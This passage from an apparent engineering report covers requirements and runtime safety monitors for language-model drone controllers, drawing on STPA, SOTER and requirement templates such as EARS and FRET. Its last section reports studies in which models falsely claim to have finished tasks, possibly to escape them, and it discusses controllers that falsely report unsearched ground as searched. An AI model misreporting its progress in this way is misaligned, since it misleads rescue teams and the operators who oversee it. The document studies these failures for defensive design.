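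Another gap was that the team couldn't easily change the limits of the automatic cut-off, which disabled the agent if the aircraft flew too fast or left its permitted altitude range. They could therefore test the cut-off only by flying to the real limits. The remote pilot also had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display showed an "autonomy mode", but this didn't always mean the agent was in control. A search drone's screen would mislead its operator in the same way if it showed "searching" while the drone waited for the model's next answer.

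By then the aircraft's design was fixed, so the team had to cover some of the gaps with test procedures, which Bowers and Thomas call heavy-handed. They recommend doing the analysis during design and suggest at least five days for a detailed one, preferably with the test team and the operators in the same room.

Neither study involved a language model, but Elena Charnetzki of the research organisation MITRE presented an STPA of a system in which an LLM uses stored documents to help intelligence analysts. According to the Systems Engineering Research Center's (2025) report on the workshop, she stressed that an evaluation must cover people's ability to detect the model's errors as well as the model's performance. Her point also applies to an operator who reads a drone's progress reports, although her system doesn't fly anything.

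### How a monitor lets an unproven controller fly

Test flights need a safeguard that works even if the controller fails. The standards body ASTM International describes the usual design in *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021). An *input manager* checks the sensor data, and a *safety monitor* determines whether the aircraft is about to break a limit. If it is, a switch transfers control from the controller to a *recovery function*, such as a routine that turns the aircraft away from a boundary or lands it.

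The monitor has to predict because recovery takes time. Suppose the drone is flying at 8 m/s towards the edge of its permitted area. Sensing takes 0.2 seconds, deciding takes 0.3, and the recovery function needs another 0.5 to start braking. The drone covers 8 m in that second. If it then brakes at 2 m/s², it needs another 16 m to stop (8² / (2 × 2)). The monitor must therefore act at least 24 m before the edge. In its 2017 edition of the standard, ASTM International calls this inner line a "soft limit" and requires it to allow for all such delays.

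The idea goes back to the *Simplex* architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Simplex pairs an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe with a simpler, safe controller. A *decision module* chooses between them. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) turned this design into a programming framework for robots and proved that it works under stated conditions.

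Their decision module runs at a fixed interval, Δ. While the advanced controller is flying, the module works out every state the drone could reach within 2Δ, whatever commands the controller might send. If any of these states is unsafe, the safe controller takes over. The module checks two intervals ahead so that the safe controller has a chance to act before the drone can leave the safe region. The advanced controller gets control back once no command could take the drone out of that region within 2Δ.

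An unproven advanced controller can fly because the proof by Desai and colleagues covers whatever commands it can send. Apart from some conditions on timing, they need to know only which commands the advanced controller can send, not how it chooses them. Most of the proof concerns the safe controller. A language model could therefore replace the advanced controller if it kept to the assumed commands and timing. The alternative is to test the controller until its safety is beyond doubt, and Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that this could take hundreds of billions of hours.

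The battery module in SOTER is a simple example. Let *b* be the charge left, *c* the most charge that the drone could use in the next 2Δ, and *L* the charge it needs to land from its greatest height. The safe controller takes over when *b* − *c* < *L*. If *L* is 15% and *c* is 2%, it takes over when the charge drops below 17%. A rule for a deadline could take the same form, with time in place of charge. But SOTER's safe controller lands the drone wherever it is, while a search drone may have to cross a river before it can land.

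A monitor reduces performance somewhat. On a short course, the drone took 10 seconds with only the advanced controller, which risked hitting obstacles, 24 seconds with only the safe one, and 14 seconds with the decision module switching between them.

Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight, covering about 1,500 km. The safe controllers took over and avoided a possible failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched to the safe controller, but the computer hadn't run it soon enough. The proof assumes each program runs on schedule, which an ordinary operating system doesn't guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but left that for later work.

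If the two counts don't overlap, 34 of 143 rescues, nearly one in four, came too late. A requirement to act in time should therefore apply to the monitor as well as the controller.

Hobbs and colleagues planned to use a gentler kind of monitor called a *filter*, which changes each command only as much as needed to keep the aircraft within its limits. The aircraft flies more smoothly than it would if control kept switching between two programs.

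### Harris's test flights

Matthew Harris is the co-founder and chief technology officer of SAIF Autonomy, the company behind the monitor in these tests. In September 2025 he presented the project at a workshop in Washington on artificial intelligence and systems engineering. The aim was to experiment with an LLM controller on a small drone, with a monitor to keep it safe, and to find requirements in the process. Harris reports four scenarios:

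1. **Zones with time limits.** Some areas were closed to the drone at certain times. The monitor respected the restrictions and prevented any violation, for both circular zones and polygons.
2. **Another aircraft.** The monitor predicted a conflict with an aircraft that wasn't cooperating. It steered the drone east to avoid the other aircraft, and the drone then completed its mission.
3. **A search by the LLM controller.** The monitor kept the drone within its restrictions throughout the search.
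4. **A narrow air corridor.** The drone got through, with the monitor making many small corrections to its path.

From this work Harris drew up five requirements for the LLM controller. His wording is in quotation marks.

| Title | Requirement for the LLM controller |
|---|---|
| Mission Constraints Awareness | It "shall incorporate known operational constraints", such as no-fly zones, into its planning "to avoid obviously infeasible or unsafe actions". |
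| RTA Feedback | It "shall handle cases where its command is denied" by the monitor. |
| Command Formalism and Bounded Output | It "shall output commands in a formal language/format". |
| State Awareness and Timely Goal Execution | It "shall be aware of mission progress". |
| Safety in Language Understanding | Its understanding of language "should be constrained to prevent dangerous misinterpretations". |

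He also drew up five for the monitor.

| Title | Requirement for the RTA monitor |
|---|---|
| Recovery Action Effectiveness | Each recovery function "shall be proven to bring the UAV to a safe state" for the type of violation it handles. |
| Minimal Mission Interference | "The RTA should aim to preserve mission objectives while assuring safety." |
| Switching Stability | It "shall avoid frequent toggling" that could destabilise the drone or annoy the people supervising it. |
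| Performance and Latency | Its decisions "shall occur within a bounded latency". |
| Transparency and Logging | It "shall log all interventions and the reasons" and let an operator or auditor see its status. |

The fourth requirement for the controller has "Timely Goal Execution" in its title, but its text doesn't mention time. The monitor has a time requirement, but it doesn't include a figure. In its standard, ASTM International uses "shall" only for statements with enough detail to check compliance, such as threshold values or test methods. Most of Harris's requirements don't yet have that much detail.

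It's also unclear how the flights led to the requirements. Harris doesn't name the model, list the stakeholders, or give the number of runs or any measure of timeliness in the text of his slides. He labels only the third scenario as an LLM flight, so a conventional controller may have flown the other three.

His results mainly describe what the monitor did. For the LLM search, he reports that the drone broke no restrictions, but not whether it covered the area, how long it took or whether the model detected that the search was complete. He doesn't describe a flight in which the model lost track of its progress, so it is unclear whether the progress requirement came from one.

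The Systems Engineering Research Center's workshop report adds a little in its summary of the talk, under "Test and Evaluation". The summary mentions live trials, in which the monitor predicted and prevented violations in real time, but does not specify which scenarios were live. It also says that natural-language control reduced the operators' mental workload, but gives no measurement. Its list of the controller's requirements covers constraints, command formats and language, but omits mission progress and the handling of refused commands.

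Harris's company had a commercial interest in the monitor doing well, so the four successes need independent confirmation. The requirements are less of a concern, although a company that sells monitors also benefits if people think controllers need them. The project is best treated as a source of plausible candidate requirements. It does not show how often LLM controllers lose track of a mission, or that a controller that met all five requirements would be safe.

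### What each method finds and misses

In Ramos Silva and Burke's system, models sent "go to" straight after "take off". An STPA team could have predicted this error, because the command comes too early if the drone hasn't gained height. But they would have listed it among dozens of others, without evidence that models make it. Watching a model control a drone shows which errors it makes in practice, and so which to fix first.

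Analysis is better than test flights for situations that are too dangerous or expensive to fly. A team can ask on paper what happens if the drone turns for home just as a helicopter arrives. It can also find confusing displays and missing information before anyone builds the system. But analysis depends on the analysts' imagination and assumptions. Desai and colleagues had a proof, but a scheduling fault still crashed their simulated drone 34 times.

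Test flights are poor at finding rare failures. A controller that fails on a quarter of its missions still has about a 6% chance of completing ten in a row, so a team that flew ten successful searches might be much too confident.

A monitor also affects what a team learns from a flight. It intervenes when the drone approaches a boundary, but does nothing when the controller skips a strip of woodland. A team that studies only the interventions will write requirements only about boundaries. To learn about progress and timing, the team also needs to record which ground the camera covered and when the controller sent each command.

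The monitor can also make a poor controller look good. A drone that gets through a corridor with many small corrections from the monitor may have a controller that can barely fly it. In the 2017 edition of its standard, ASTM International warned that repeated recoveries in a single mission may indicate that the controller isn't performing properly.

The two methods work best in sequence. A team can do the analysis while the design is still easy to change, then plan flights to provoke the unsafe control actions on its list. For the walker search, the team could simulate a stronger wind on leg 8 and see when the controller turns back. It could also have the operator ask about an unfinished leg while the drone is flying home, and see whether the controller breaks off the return. The team can then update the analysis with any unexpected behaviour.

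### Can engineers trust the monitor?

A monitor helps only if engineers can show that it works, and this may be no easier than showing that the controller does. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that an aircraft may need several monitors and several recovery functions, and that some decision logic has to choose between them using uncertain information. This logic could become so complex that it needs machine learning itself, which would make it at least as hard to assure as the controller.

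Current aviation practice lets engineers put a less rigorously developed AI component behind a monitor, but only if the monitor correctly detects all of the component's failures under all operating conditions. They must also show that no failure of the AI can disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think that isolating the AI and the monitor from each other may prevent this, but they are unsure whether anyone can achieve the required detection.

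They also say that the prospects are better, and formal verification may be possible, if engineers can specify the decision logic precisely. The proof by Desai and colleagues supports this, because it treats the advanced controller as a black box. To check whether a drone is about to cross a boundary, a monitor needs the boundary, the drone's position and speed, and a worst-case estimate of how it can move. This check doesn't get harder when a language model replaces a simple script. However, the proof relies on trustworthy position estimates, and the drone in their case study faced no wind and only fixed obstacles known in advance.

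This answer helps more with some requirements than with others. A deadline is almost as easy to monitor as a boundary, since the monitor mainly needs a clock, the distance home and a cautious estimate of the wind. Because the estimate is cautious, the monitor will sometimes call the drone back when there was time for another leg.

Mission progress is much harder to monitor. To catch a controller that wrongly reports the north bank as searched, the monitor has to determine whether the camera could have shown a person through the trees and fog. Nobody has a precise specification for that, and the monitor would have to solve much the same problem as the controller.

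## Writing requirements that can be checked

Harris's requirements for an LLM controller list reasonable concerns, but a tester couldn't use them yet. "Shall be aware of mission progress" doesn't specify anything to measure, and "dangerous misinterpretations" doesn't define which mistakes count. Systems engineers already have methods for making such requirements checkable. Most of these methods predate LLM controllers but still apply, because a tester can judge any controller by its commands and reports.

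### The tests a requirement must pass

The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), lists nine characteristics of a good requirement and 42 rules for achieving them. Five tests catch most of the likely faults in requirements for a search drone. The figures in these examples and in the rewritten requirements further down are illustrative.

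| Test | A requirement that fails | A better version |
|---|---|---|
| One demand | "The controller shall avoid closed zones and report its position." | Two separate requirements |
| One named subject | "Closed zones shall be avoided." | "The route checker shall reject each route that crosses a closed zone." |
| Measurable | "The controller shall report threats promptly." | "When the camera software detects an aircraft, the controller shall alert the operator within 2 seconds." |
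| Verifiable | "The drone shall be able to hold its position." | "When the operator orders a hold, the drone shall stay within 3 m of its position for 60 seconds." |
| Feasible | "The controller shall interpret every command correctly." | "The controller shall interpret at least 98% of the commands in the agreed test set correctly." |

The phrase "be able to" is a problem in a requirement because, as INCOSE (2023) points out, a system that succeeds once in 100 attempts is arguably "able" to do the job. The phrase is acceptable in a statement of what stakeholders need, which engineers then turn into requirements. Harris's list is more useful if we read it as a list of needs.

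A requirement should also state when it applies. INCOSE considers it a common error to write every requirement as if it always applied. For example, a military drone was required to transmit continuously, even in Stealth Mode.

A well-worded requirement can still be wrong. "The drone shall land within 18,000 seconds of launch" has one subject, one demand and a figure, but the figure has an extra zero if the intended limit was 1,800. INCOSE therefore separates checking the wording from checking that the requirement expresses what the stakeholders meant. Software can check some of the wording, but in 2023 INCOSE knew of no tool that could check the meaning against what stakeholders intended.

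### EARS: five kinds of sentence

Stakeholders usually write requirements in unrestricted everyday language, and its ambiguities carry over into every later stage of a project. *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS)* (Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2009) addresses this problem with a small set of sentence templates. Each template has a keyword that shows what kind of condition follows, except the one for requirements that always apply.

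| Keyword | What it introduces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | A demand that always applies | "The flight recorder shall store the drone's position once per second." |
| While | A state | "While the drone is airborne, the controller shall send its current task to the operator every 60 seconds." |
| When | An event | "When the operator orders a return, the controller shall send 'return home' within 5 seconds." |
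| If … then | An unwanted event | "If the camera fails, then the controller shall alert the operator within 5 seconds." |
| Where | An optional feature | "Where the drone carries a thermal camera, the flight recorder shall store one thermal image per second." |

Writers can combine EARS keywords. *Banff, Canada, 2018*, an overview from an EARS workshop, gives the example of an aircraft that may deploy its thrust reverser *while* it is on the ground and *when* the pilot commands reverse thrust. If either condition is not met, the system stays as it is.

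EARS needs no special software, and a rescue coordinator can read requirements written with it. But a requirement can fit an EARS template and still be imprecise. *Requirements Engineering I* (Glinz, 2021) includes the example "The control system shall prevent engine overspeed." This follows the template for requirements that always apply, but a tester would still need to know what speed is too fast.

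### FRET: five fields and a formula

In NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), the engineer writes requirements in FRETish, a restricted form of English, and the software turns each sentence into a logical formula that other programs can check. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, explains that a sentence has five fields besides the word "shall". For example, an engineer could write "In flight mode, if route_rejected, the route_checker shall within 2 seconds satisfy operator_alerted."

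| Field | What it answers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (optional) | During which part of the run does the requirement apply? | In flight mode |
| Condition (optional) | What has to become true before it takes effect? | if route_rejected |
| Component | Which component has to comply? | the route_checker |
| Timing (optional) | When must the response occur? | within 2 seconds |
| Response | What must be true? | satisfy operator_alerted |

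If an engineer leaves out the timing field, it defaults to "eventually". This is dangerous for a drone with a deadline, because an alert sent an hour after landing would still meet the requirement.

Filling in the fields also reveals differences that are easy to miss in ordinary English. A NASA tutorial takes the requirement that an autopilot maintain altitude "whenever altitude hold is selected" and translates it as "if altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude". But a FRETish condition is a trigger, so once the pilot selects altitude hold, "always" applies for the rest of the run. If the pilot later switches the hold off and descends, that violates the requirement. Another NASA presentation puts the "if" inside the response, so the autopilot must maintain altitude only while the hold is on.

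FRET helps engineers catch such mistakes. It displays an explanation of each requirement in words and a diagram, and engineers can switch signals on and off in its simulator to see when the requirement fails. Giannakopoulou and colleagues report that developers need help at first but learn quickly, because their requirements fall into recurring patterns. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), which describes four case studies, engineers have also used FRETish requirements to check a system while it runs, which is called runtime verification. A requirement in this form could therefore be used for testing before the flight and for checking during it.

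FRET does not make a vague word precise. If an engineer writes "the controller shall always satisfy aware_of_progress", FRET will produce a formula, but the engineer then has to connect "aware_of_progress" to a real signal in the software, and no such signal exists.

### From "be aware" to reports and actions

A requirement about a model's inner state has to be restated as a requirement about what the model reports or does. If two controllers send the same commands and reports in every test, but only one is "aware" of the mission's progress, a tester can't tell which one it is, and the difference doesn't matter to the rescue team.

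Asking a language model whether it is aware of its situation doesn't establish that it is. The model can produce a fluent account of a search and still turn for home too late. It can also turn back on time for the wrong reason, for example because it has confused one leg of the route with another. A requirement on reports needs an independent record to compare them with, such as the camera's coverage, and a requirement on actions needs a rule for which action is right in which situation.

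"Understand" also needs to be rewritten as something testers can check. The controller's understanding of "be back by half past two" matters because it affects the deadline the controller writes into the mission specification and the time it brings the drone home. Testers can compare both with what the operator intended. Awareness of progress takes more work to specify, because someone first has to define progress. Three of Harris's other requirements can already be rewritten in a form testers can check.

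### Using known constraints in planning

Harris requires the controller to "incorporate known operational constraints" into its planning "to avoid obviously infeasible or unsafe actions". "Known" doesn't specify who must know the constraints, and people will disagree about which actions are "obviously" infeasible or unsafe. "Incorporate" describes a step inside the model, which could include a no-fly zone in its reasoning and still plan a route through it.

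Han and colleagues warn that a model may ignore a battery or weather limit, or produce a plan that sounds coherent but no drone could carry out. Giving the model better information helps to some extent. Chen and colleagues describe systems that look up regulations, maps and no-fly zones and add them to the model's input. But a model given the right map may still fail to follow it, so meeting the requirements shouldn't depend on any single component.

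| Component | New requirement | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| LLM controller | "When the operator confirms a mission specification, the LLM controller shall produce a route that passes the route check within three attempts." | At least 95% of the missions in a test set |
| Route checker (ordinary software) | "When the LLM controller submits a route, the route checker shall reject the route if it crosses a closed zone." | No acceptances among test routes that cross one |
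| RTA monitor | "When the drone comes within stopping distance of a closed zone, the RTA monitor shall transfer control to the recovery function within 0.5 seconds." | The delay in the flight log |

The safety of the route now depends on the checker, which is simple enough to test thoroughly. The requirement for the model itself is about usefulness, because if all its routes fail the check, the system is safe but never searches anything. The monitor is still needed because wind can push a drone off a permitted route.

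A second rule could have the checker test whether the route is short enough to fly in the time available. In the walker search, the ten legs and the gaps between them come to 6,360 m. With 800 m to get there and at most 1,200 m to get back, the drone needs up to 1,393 seconds in the worst wind, which is within the 1,800 allowed. If the model's plan repeated five of the legs, it would add at least 3,000 m, or 500 seconds. The total could then reach 1,893 seconds, so the checker should reject the plan before take-off.

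Han and colleagues also warn that a model may add a constraint that does not exist. If it added a no-fly zone over the north bank's woodland, the route would leave the woodland out and still pass every check for violations. A further requirement could catch this error: "For each part of the search area that the route omits, the LLM controller shall cite the constraint that excludes it." The checker can then check whether that constraint is in the mission specification.

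### Putting commands in a fixed format

"Shall output commands in a formal language/format" is the easiest of Harris's requirements to repair. It doesn't identify the format, and INCOSE advises against using a slash because readers can't tell whether it means "and" or "or". The requirement also leaves out what should happen when the model gets the format wrong.

Early systems often relied on instructions to the model. *REAL* (2023) told the model to answer only with the names of functions that the drone's controller could execute, such as "emergency_landing", along with a reason. Such an instruction makes invalid output less likely but can't rule it out. For fleets of drones, Han and colleagues recommend structured message formats and local validators, which are programs that check each message before anything acts on it. The same approach works for a single drone.

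The main requirement then applies to ordinary software: "When the LLM controller sends a command that does not match the command format, the command filter shall reject the command and return the reason within 0.5 seconds." The format should list the permitted commands, the units and the range of each value, so that the filter can reject a height of 4,000 m as well as a misspelt function name. A tester can feed the filter thousands of malformed commands and count how many get through, with a target of zero.

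The model also needs a target, such as "at least 99% of the LLM controller's commands shall match the command format." If a search takes 60 commands and errors are independent, a 99% success rate gives a 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, chance that all 60 are correct, so nearly half of all searches would include at least one rejection. This may be acceptable if the model corrects itself in a few seconds, but not if it repeats the same error while the battery drains.

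A correctly formatted command can still be wrong. "Fly leg 7" is valid even if the drone has already searched leg 7, so a requirement on command format can't replace the requirements on planning and progress.

### Avoiding dangerous misinterpretations

Harris's last requirement for the controller is that its understanding of language "should be constrained to prevent dangerous misinterpretations". "Should" makes this a recommendation, and it isn't clear who should do the constraining. The word "dangerous" is a larger problem, because the same misinterpretation can be harmless on one mission and fatal on another.

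The hazard analysis can define which misinterpretations are dangerous. For the walker search, a misinterpretation could count as dangerous if it leads to one of the hazards on the team's list. Recording a later deadline than the operator meant could leave the drone in airspace that a helicopter needs. Recording a smaller search area could lead the team to cross off ground that nobody has searched. Recording an earlier deadline wastes flying time, but it leads to neither hazard as long as the team knows which ground is still unsearched.

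The model's requirement could then be: "When the operator gives a mission-level command, the LLM controller shall record the area and deadline without a dangerous error." Testers would need a set of commands, each labelled with the intended area and deadline. If operators will speak their orders, the set would also need to include accents, background noise and local place names. Testers could require, for example, no more than one dangerous error in 1,000 commands, and count harmless errors separately.

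No model is likely to reach an error rate of zero, so a second requirement should apply to ordinary software: "While the mission specification lacks the operator's confirmation, the command filter shall reject the take-off command." Testers can check this requirement completely, but the safeguard works only if the operator reads the specification before confirming it.

The RTA monitor can do little about misinterpretations. It can keep the drone out of a closed zone however the model interprets a command, but if the model gets a deadline wrong, the monitor will enforce the wrong deadline.

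### What the controller must never do

Most of these requirements describe what a component must do. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that engineers should also write *negative requirements* for AI, which state what the system must not do under any conditions, because AI can behave in ways its designers didn't predict. Their US Naval Postgraduate School thesis concerns undersea vehicles, which often can't contact an operator. Their examples of prohibited behaviour include entering restricted areas and continuing a mission with degraded sensors.

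They propose to derive each negative requirement from a specific hazard, law or ethical concern and to record the connection. A separate program, the "sidecar", would run beside the AI and block any action that would break one of these requirements. It resembles an RTA monitor but also covers legal and ethical limits. Ideally a different contractor would build the sidecar, so that the people trying to improve the vehicle's performance couldn't relax the limits.

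This arrangement would suit LLM controllers because their models change often. A new model may plan differently, but the prohibitions stay the same, so the team can rerun the same tests. Fasano and Silva also expect commanders to trust a short list of enforced limits more readily than an explanation of how the AI reaches its decisions.

However, Fasano and Silva apply the framework in their thesis to an imagined vehicle and leave empirical testing to future work, so they can't show that it prevents accidents or increases trust.

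Their proposal also conflicts with INCOSE's advice to avoid "not" and "never". INCOSE argues that "not" implies "not ever", which nobody can verify in finite time. A thousand flights outside a closed zone don't prove the drone will stay out on the next one. INCOSE does allow "not" where testers can verify it unambiguously.

Engineers can keep the prohibition as the goal and require a component to take a specific action that supports it. For example, the goal "The drone shall never enter a closed zone" supports the requirement that the monitor transfer control within 0.5 seconds. With the delays and braking worked out earlier, a drone flying at 8 m/s needs 24 m to stop. A tester can fly the drone toward the boundary, start a clock when it is 24 m away, and check whether the monitor transfers control in time. A pass shows that this safeguard works under the tested conditions, which is a weaker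 claim than "never" but one a team can establish.

A harder objection is that no list of prohibitions is complete. INCOSE notes that there are many things a system should not do, and engineers will think of only some of them. A controller that falsely reports a foggy field as searched breaks no rule about airspace, speed or height. If nobody has written a rule against false reports, the sidecar will let them through.

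Tracing each prohibition to a hazard helps the team find gaps, but the list can only be as complete as the hazard analysis. For single commands, it is better to list what the system permits and block everything else, as the command filter does. This doesn't work for sequences of commands, because "fly one more leg" is acceptable until the drone has done it too often. Prohibitions are therefore best for a few severe outcomes that software can detect, and they can't replace requirements that the system do its job.

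### Do templates and controlled language help?

EARS and FRETish are two of many *controlled languages*, which restrict vocabulary and grammar to reduce ambiguity. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026), a systematic review, also cites languages and templates for car systems, embedded systems and security. Several recent studies have looked at whether language models can do the tedious work of rewriting requirements in these languages and templates.

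Darif, Benlagote and El Boussaidi (2026), in *Evaluating Template- and Model-Guided LLMs for Requirements Specification*, gave three models 98 requirements from an avionics standard. The models had to split them where necessary and rewrite them in a template with conditions and a single action. The researchers' reference answer, prepared beforehand, contained 146 requirements. GPT-5.4 did best, with correctness scores of 0.83 on one set and 0.75 on the other when its instructions included eight worked examples.

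Those scores are good enough for a first draft, but too low for the output to be used without review. They may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had already published the reference answers, and a model's training data could have included them. Adding passages from the standard to the worked examples made the results worse, possibly because the extra text distracted the model. A team could therefore start with a few good examples from its own project before building anything more elaborate.

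Controlled language can also be an intermediate step between a requirement and a formula. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) reports that in one project, translating ambiguous requirements into FRETish first gave significantly more accurate formulas than translating them directly. The paper presents this as an observation, without figures, so it is only weak evidence. Its main contribution is to extend FRETish to requirements that include probabilities. LLM controllers will need this extension because many requirements on a model can only demand success in a stated share of cases.

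Engineers may not want to learn a controlled language. Meng, Lorch and colleagues say in *Transforming Natural Language Requirements to Formalism Using LLMs* that GE Aerospace's analysis tool is underused because its structured input is hard to write. Their system lets engineers write requirements in natural language. A language model tidies each sentence in conversation with the engineer and replaces the details with placeholders to make it easier to turn into a formula. The software then restores the details using the project's glossary and translates the formula into English for the engineer to check.

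The translation back into English is useful because small words can change the meaning. In one example, a car must raise an alert "in 1 second" if the driver leaves the seatbelt unbuckled. This could mean exactly one second later or at any time within the first second. The engineer can choose between these meanings only if the English version shows the difference.

None of these three papers concerns an LLM controller. It is a separate question whether a drone built from templated requirements flies more safely than one built from ordinary prose.

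## Specifying awareness of mission progress

Harris requires that "The LLM Controller shall be aware of mission progress." To make this requirement checkable, an engineer has to define progress for the specific mission, then state what the system must record and report about it.

### Distance flown and ground seen

Suppose the search drone launched 500 seconds ago. It took 100 seconds to reach the search area and about 395 to fly five of the ten legs, so it has just finished leg 5. On leg 3, fog hid the ground from the camera.

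The drone has flown half of the legs, so the search is 50% complete by distance. Each leg covers a strip 40 m wide, a tenth of the area, and the camera has seen only four of those strips, so the search is 40% complete by area seen.

The requirement should define progress as ground seen, because the ground teams rely on the report and the walker may be lying under leg 3. Ground seen also gives a better estimate of the work left. Counting legs would give an estimate of five more, but the drone needs six to finish, and the extra leg takes at least 75 seconds. Distance flown is still worth recording as a measure of the time and battery the search has used.

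The teams can't tell from a percentage which ground is unseen. The system could divide the 600 m by 400 m area into 600 squares with 20 m sides, so that each leg covers 60 of them. After 500 seconds, the record should mark 240 squares as seen, 60 as flown over but unseen, and 300 as not yet reached.

Distance can be a misleading measure of progress on other missions too. Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*, tested 22 models on simulated drone missions, such as reading a car's number plate. For most missions they measured progress as (*d*₀ − *d*) / *d*₀, where *d*₀ and *d* are the distances to the target at the start and end. GPT-5.4 averaged 45% on this measure but completed only 2% of its missions.

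They also gave Gemini 3 Flash lower-resolution images. Its progress by distance rose from 68.4% to 75.3%, while its success rate fell from 57.1% to 42.9%. These figures are rough because the comparison covered only five missions, but an engineer who looked only at distance might have concluded that lower resolution improved performance. For a search, the distance formula can't be used during the flight because nobody knows where the target is.

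### Six demands in place of one

"Aware of mission progress" combines at least six requirements. In the table, the *progress tracker* is the part of the system that keeps the count, which could be the language model or a separate program. The numbers are illustrative.

| Demand | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Keep a current list of goals | "When the status of a goal changes, the progress tracker shall update the goal list within 5 seconds." |
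| Use measured results | "The progress tracker shall count a square as seen only if at least two photographs of it pass the image check." |
| Report progress | "While the drone is airborne, the progress tracker shall report the share of ground seen every 60 seconds, at most 2 percentage points above the true share and at most 5 below it." |
| Recognise completion | "When 95% of the squares count as seen, the LLM controller shall report the search as complete within 10 seconds." |
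| | "While fewer than 95% of the squares count as seen, the command filter shall reject the message 'search complete'." |
| Recognise an unachievable goal | "When the drone can no longer see 95% of the squares before its deadline, the progress tracker shall mark the search as unachievable within 10 seconds." |
| Notice stale information | "When the latest position is more than 2 seconds old, the progress tracker shall label the progress figure 'out of date' within 1 second." |

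The goal list records each goal as not started, under way, achieved or unachievable. A tester can compare the list with the mission specification and fail the system if the list omits a goal.

The rule on measured results stops the tracker from counting a square just because the controller sent "fly leg 3" or the autopilot reached the end of the leg. The image check is a program that rejects photographs spoiled by fog, blur or darkness. It is the weakest part of the list, because a sharp photograph of treetops could pass even if the walker is lying underneath. The search coordinator might therefore want woodland squares reported separately.

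The accuracy limits are stricter for overestimates than for underestimates because a report that is too high can keep the ground teams away from the walker, while one that is too low only wastes some effort. In the example, a controller that counted legs would report 50% when the true figure was 40%, so it would fail. The drone can cover another 8% of the area in the minute between reports, so testers should compare each report with the true share at its timestamp.

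Reporting completion needs two requirements because a controller can fail to detect that a search is complete or report completion too early. The threshold is 95% because fog or trees may hide some squares for the whole flight, so a drone required to observe every square might never finish. The commander should choose the threshold, and the completion report should list the squares that remain unsearched.

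A goal can become unachievable because the camera fails, someone closes the airspace over the unseen ground, or too little time is left. In the example, the search is still achievable. The drone has 1,300 seconds left and, even in the worst wind, needs only about 880 to fly the other five legs, repeat leg 3 and return. If it doesn't repeat leg 3, it can reach only 90%. Forecasting lateness is a separate problem, and a separate requirement covers what the drone should do about an unachievable goal.

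The limit on stale positions comes from the drone's speed. At 8 m/s the drone crosses a 20 m square in 2.5 seconds, so the tracker could assign a photograph to the wrong square if the position is older than that. The label is necessary because a figure that has stopped updating looks the same on the screen as a correct one.

Some operators already include such demands in their orders. In their flight tests, Ramos Silva and Burke told the model to check that the drone had reached each corner of a square before moving on, and in another mission to watch the drone's progress until it finished. A standing requirement would make the model monitor progress even when the operator forgot to ask. In another prompt, they told the model to send the drone to a point 50 km away, which is a simple way to test whether a model recognises an unrealistic goal.

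### Artificial situation awareness

Human-factors researchers have studied a similar kind of awareness in pilots and plant operators for decades. In 1995 Mica Endsley defined *situation awareness* as perceiving the relevant things around you, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen to them. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Governing the Transition to Action*, uses her theory and later work on human-machine teams to propose ten requirements for AI systems that advise people in safety-critical jobs. He calls them *artificial situation awareness*, and says the term doesn't imply that the system experiences being aware.

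| Requirement | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Real-time perception | Keep a current picture of the relevant facts |
| Structured comprehension | Combine the data into one coherent picture and detect anomalies |
| Projection | Estimate what will happen, and when |
| Temporal depth | Keep a history that covers seconds to weeks |
| Transparency | Let operators inspect its internal state |
| Operator state modelling | Estimate each operator's workload and attention |
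| Auditability | Make every output traceable to the data behind it |
| Governed activation | Follow explicit rules on when to inform, recommend or act |
| Inter-agent coherence | Find and resolve disagreements between its component agents |
| Self-monitoring | Check its own reliability, including the quality of its inputs |

Only perception, comprehension and projection come from Endsley's original model. The last requirement is the most useful addition for a search drone. In Hildebrandt's design for simulated air traffic control, a supervising agent watches for stale data and slow processing. When it finds either, it warns the operator and makes the system more cautious.

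The ten requirements don't mention goals or completion, presumably because controlling air traffic is a continuous job. A drone could satisfy all of them, as worded, and still report a foggy field as searched. They also contain no numbers, so an engineer would have to rewrite them much like Harris's. They are more useful as a checklist for finding omissions.

Hildebrandt describes the requirements as proposed and not yet validated. His system only gives advice and can't send commands to an aircraft, so it avoids some of the risks of an LLM controller. He expects self-monitoring to be the hardest requirement to meet, because checking a system's confidence requires knowing the right answers, which a simulator can supply but a real operation usually can't. Testers have the same problem when they check progress reports, because they have to establish how much ground the camera actually saw.

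### How often models misjudge completion

Language models often report that they have finished a task when they haven't, and some finish without reporting it. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and much of it concerns robots other than drones.

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored the two errors separately. They ran 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as finding a lamp and switching it on. Each model saw only the robot's camera view, had to track its progress from the conversation so far, and had to end each task with a report.

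GPT-5.4 ended 54.0% of its tasks with a false report, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 69.9%. Across the ten models that the researchers analysed most closely, between 65% and 88% of the false claims of success came when the model had made no progress. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had misjudged the situation or had claimed success to get out of the task.

InternVL3.5-38B had the opposite problem. It achieved the goal in 399 tasks, but in 201 of them it ran out of steps without making a report, mostly because it kept moving around the house. Doubao-Seed-1.8 achieved the goal about as often (40.4% of tasks against 39.9%) but also reported correctly in 37.1% of tasks, compared with 17.4% for InternVL3.5-38B.

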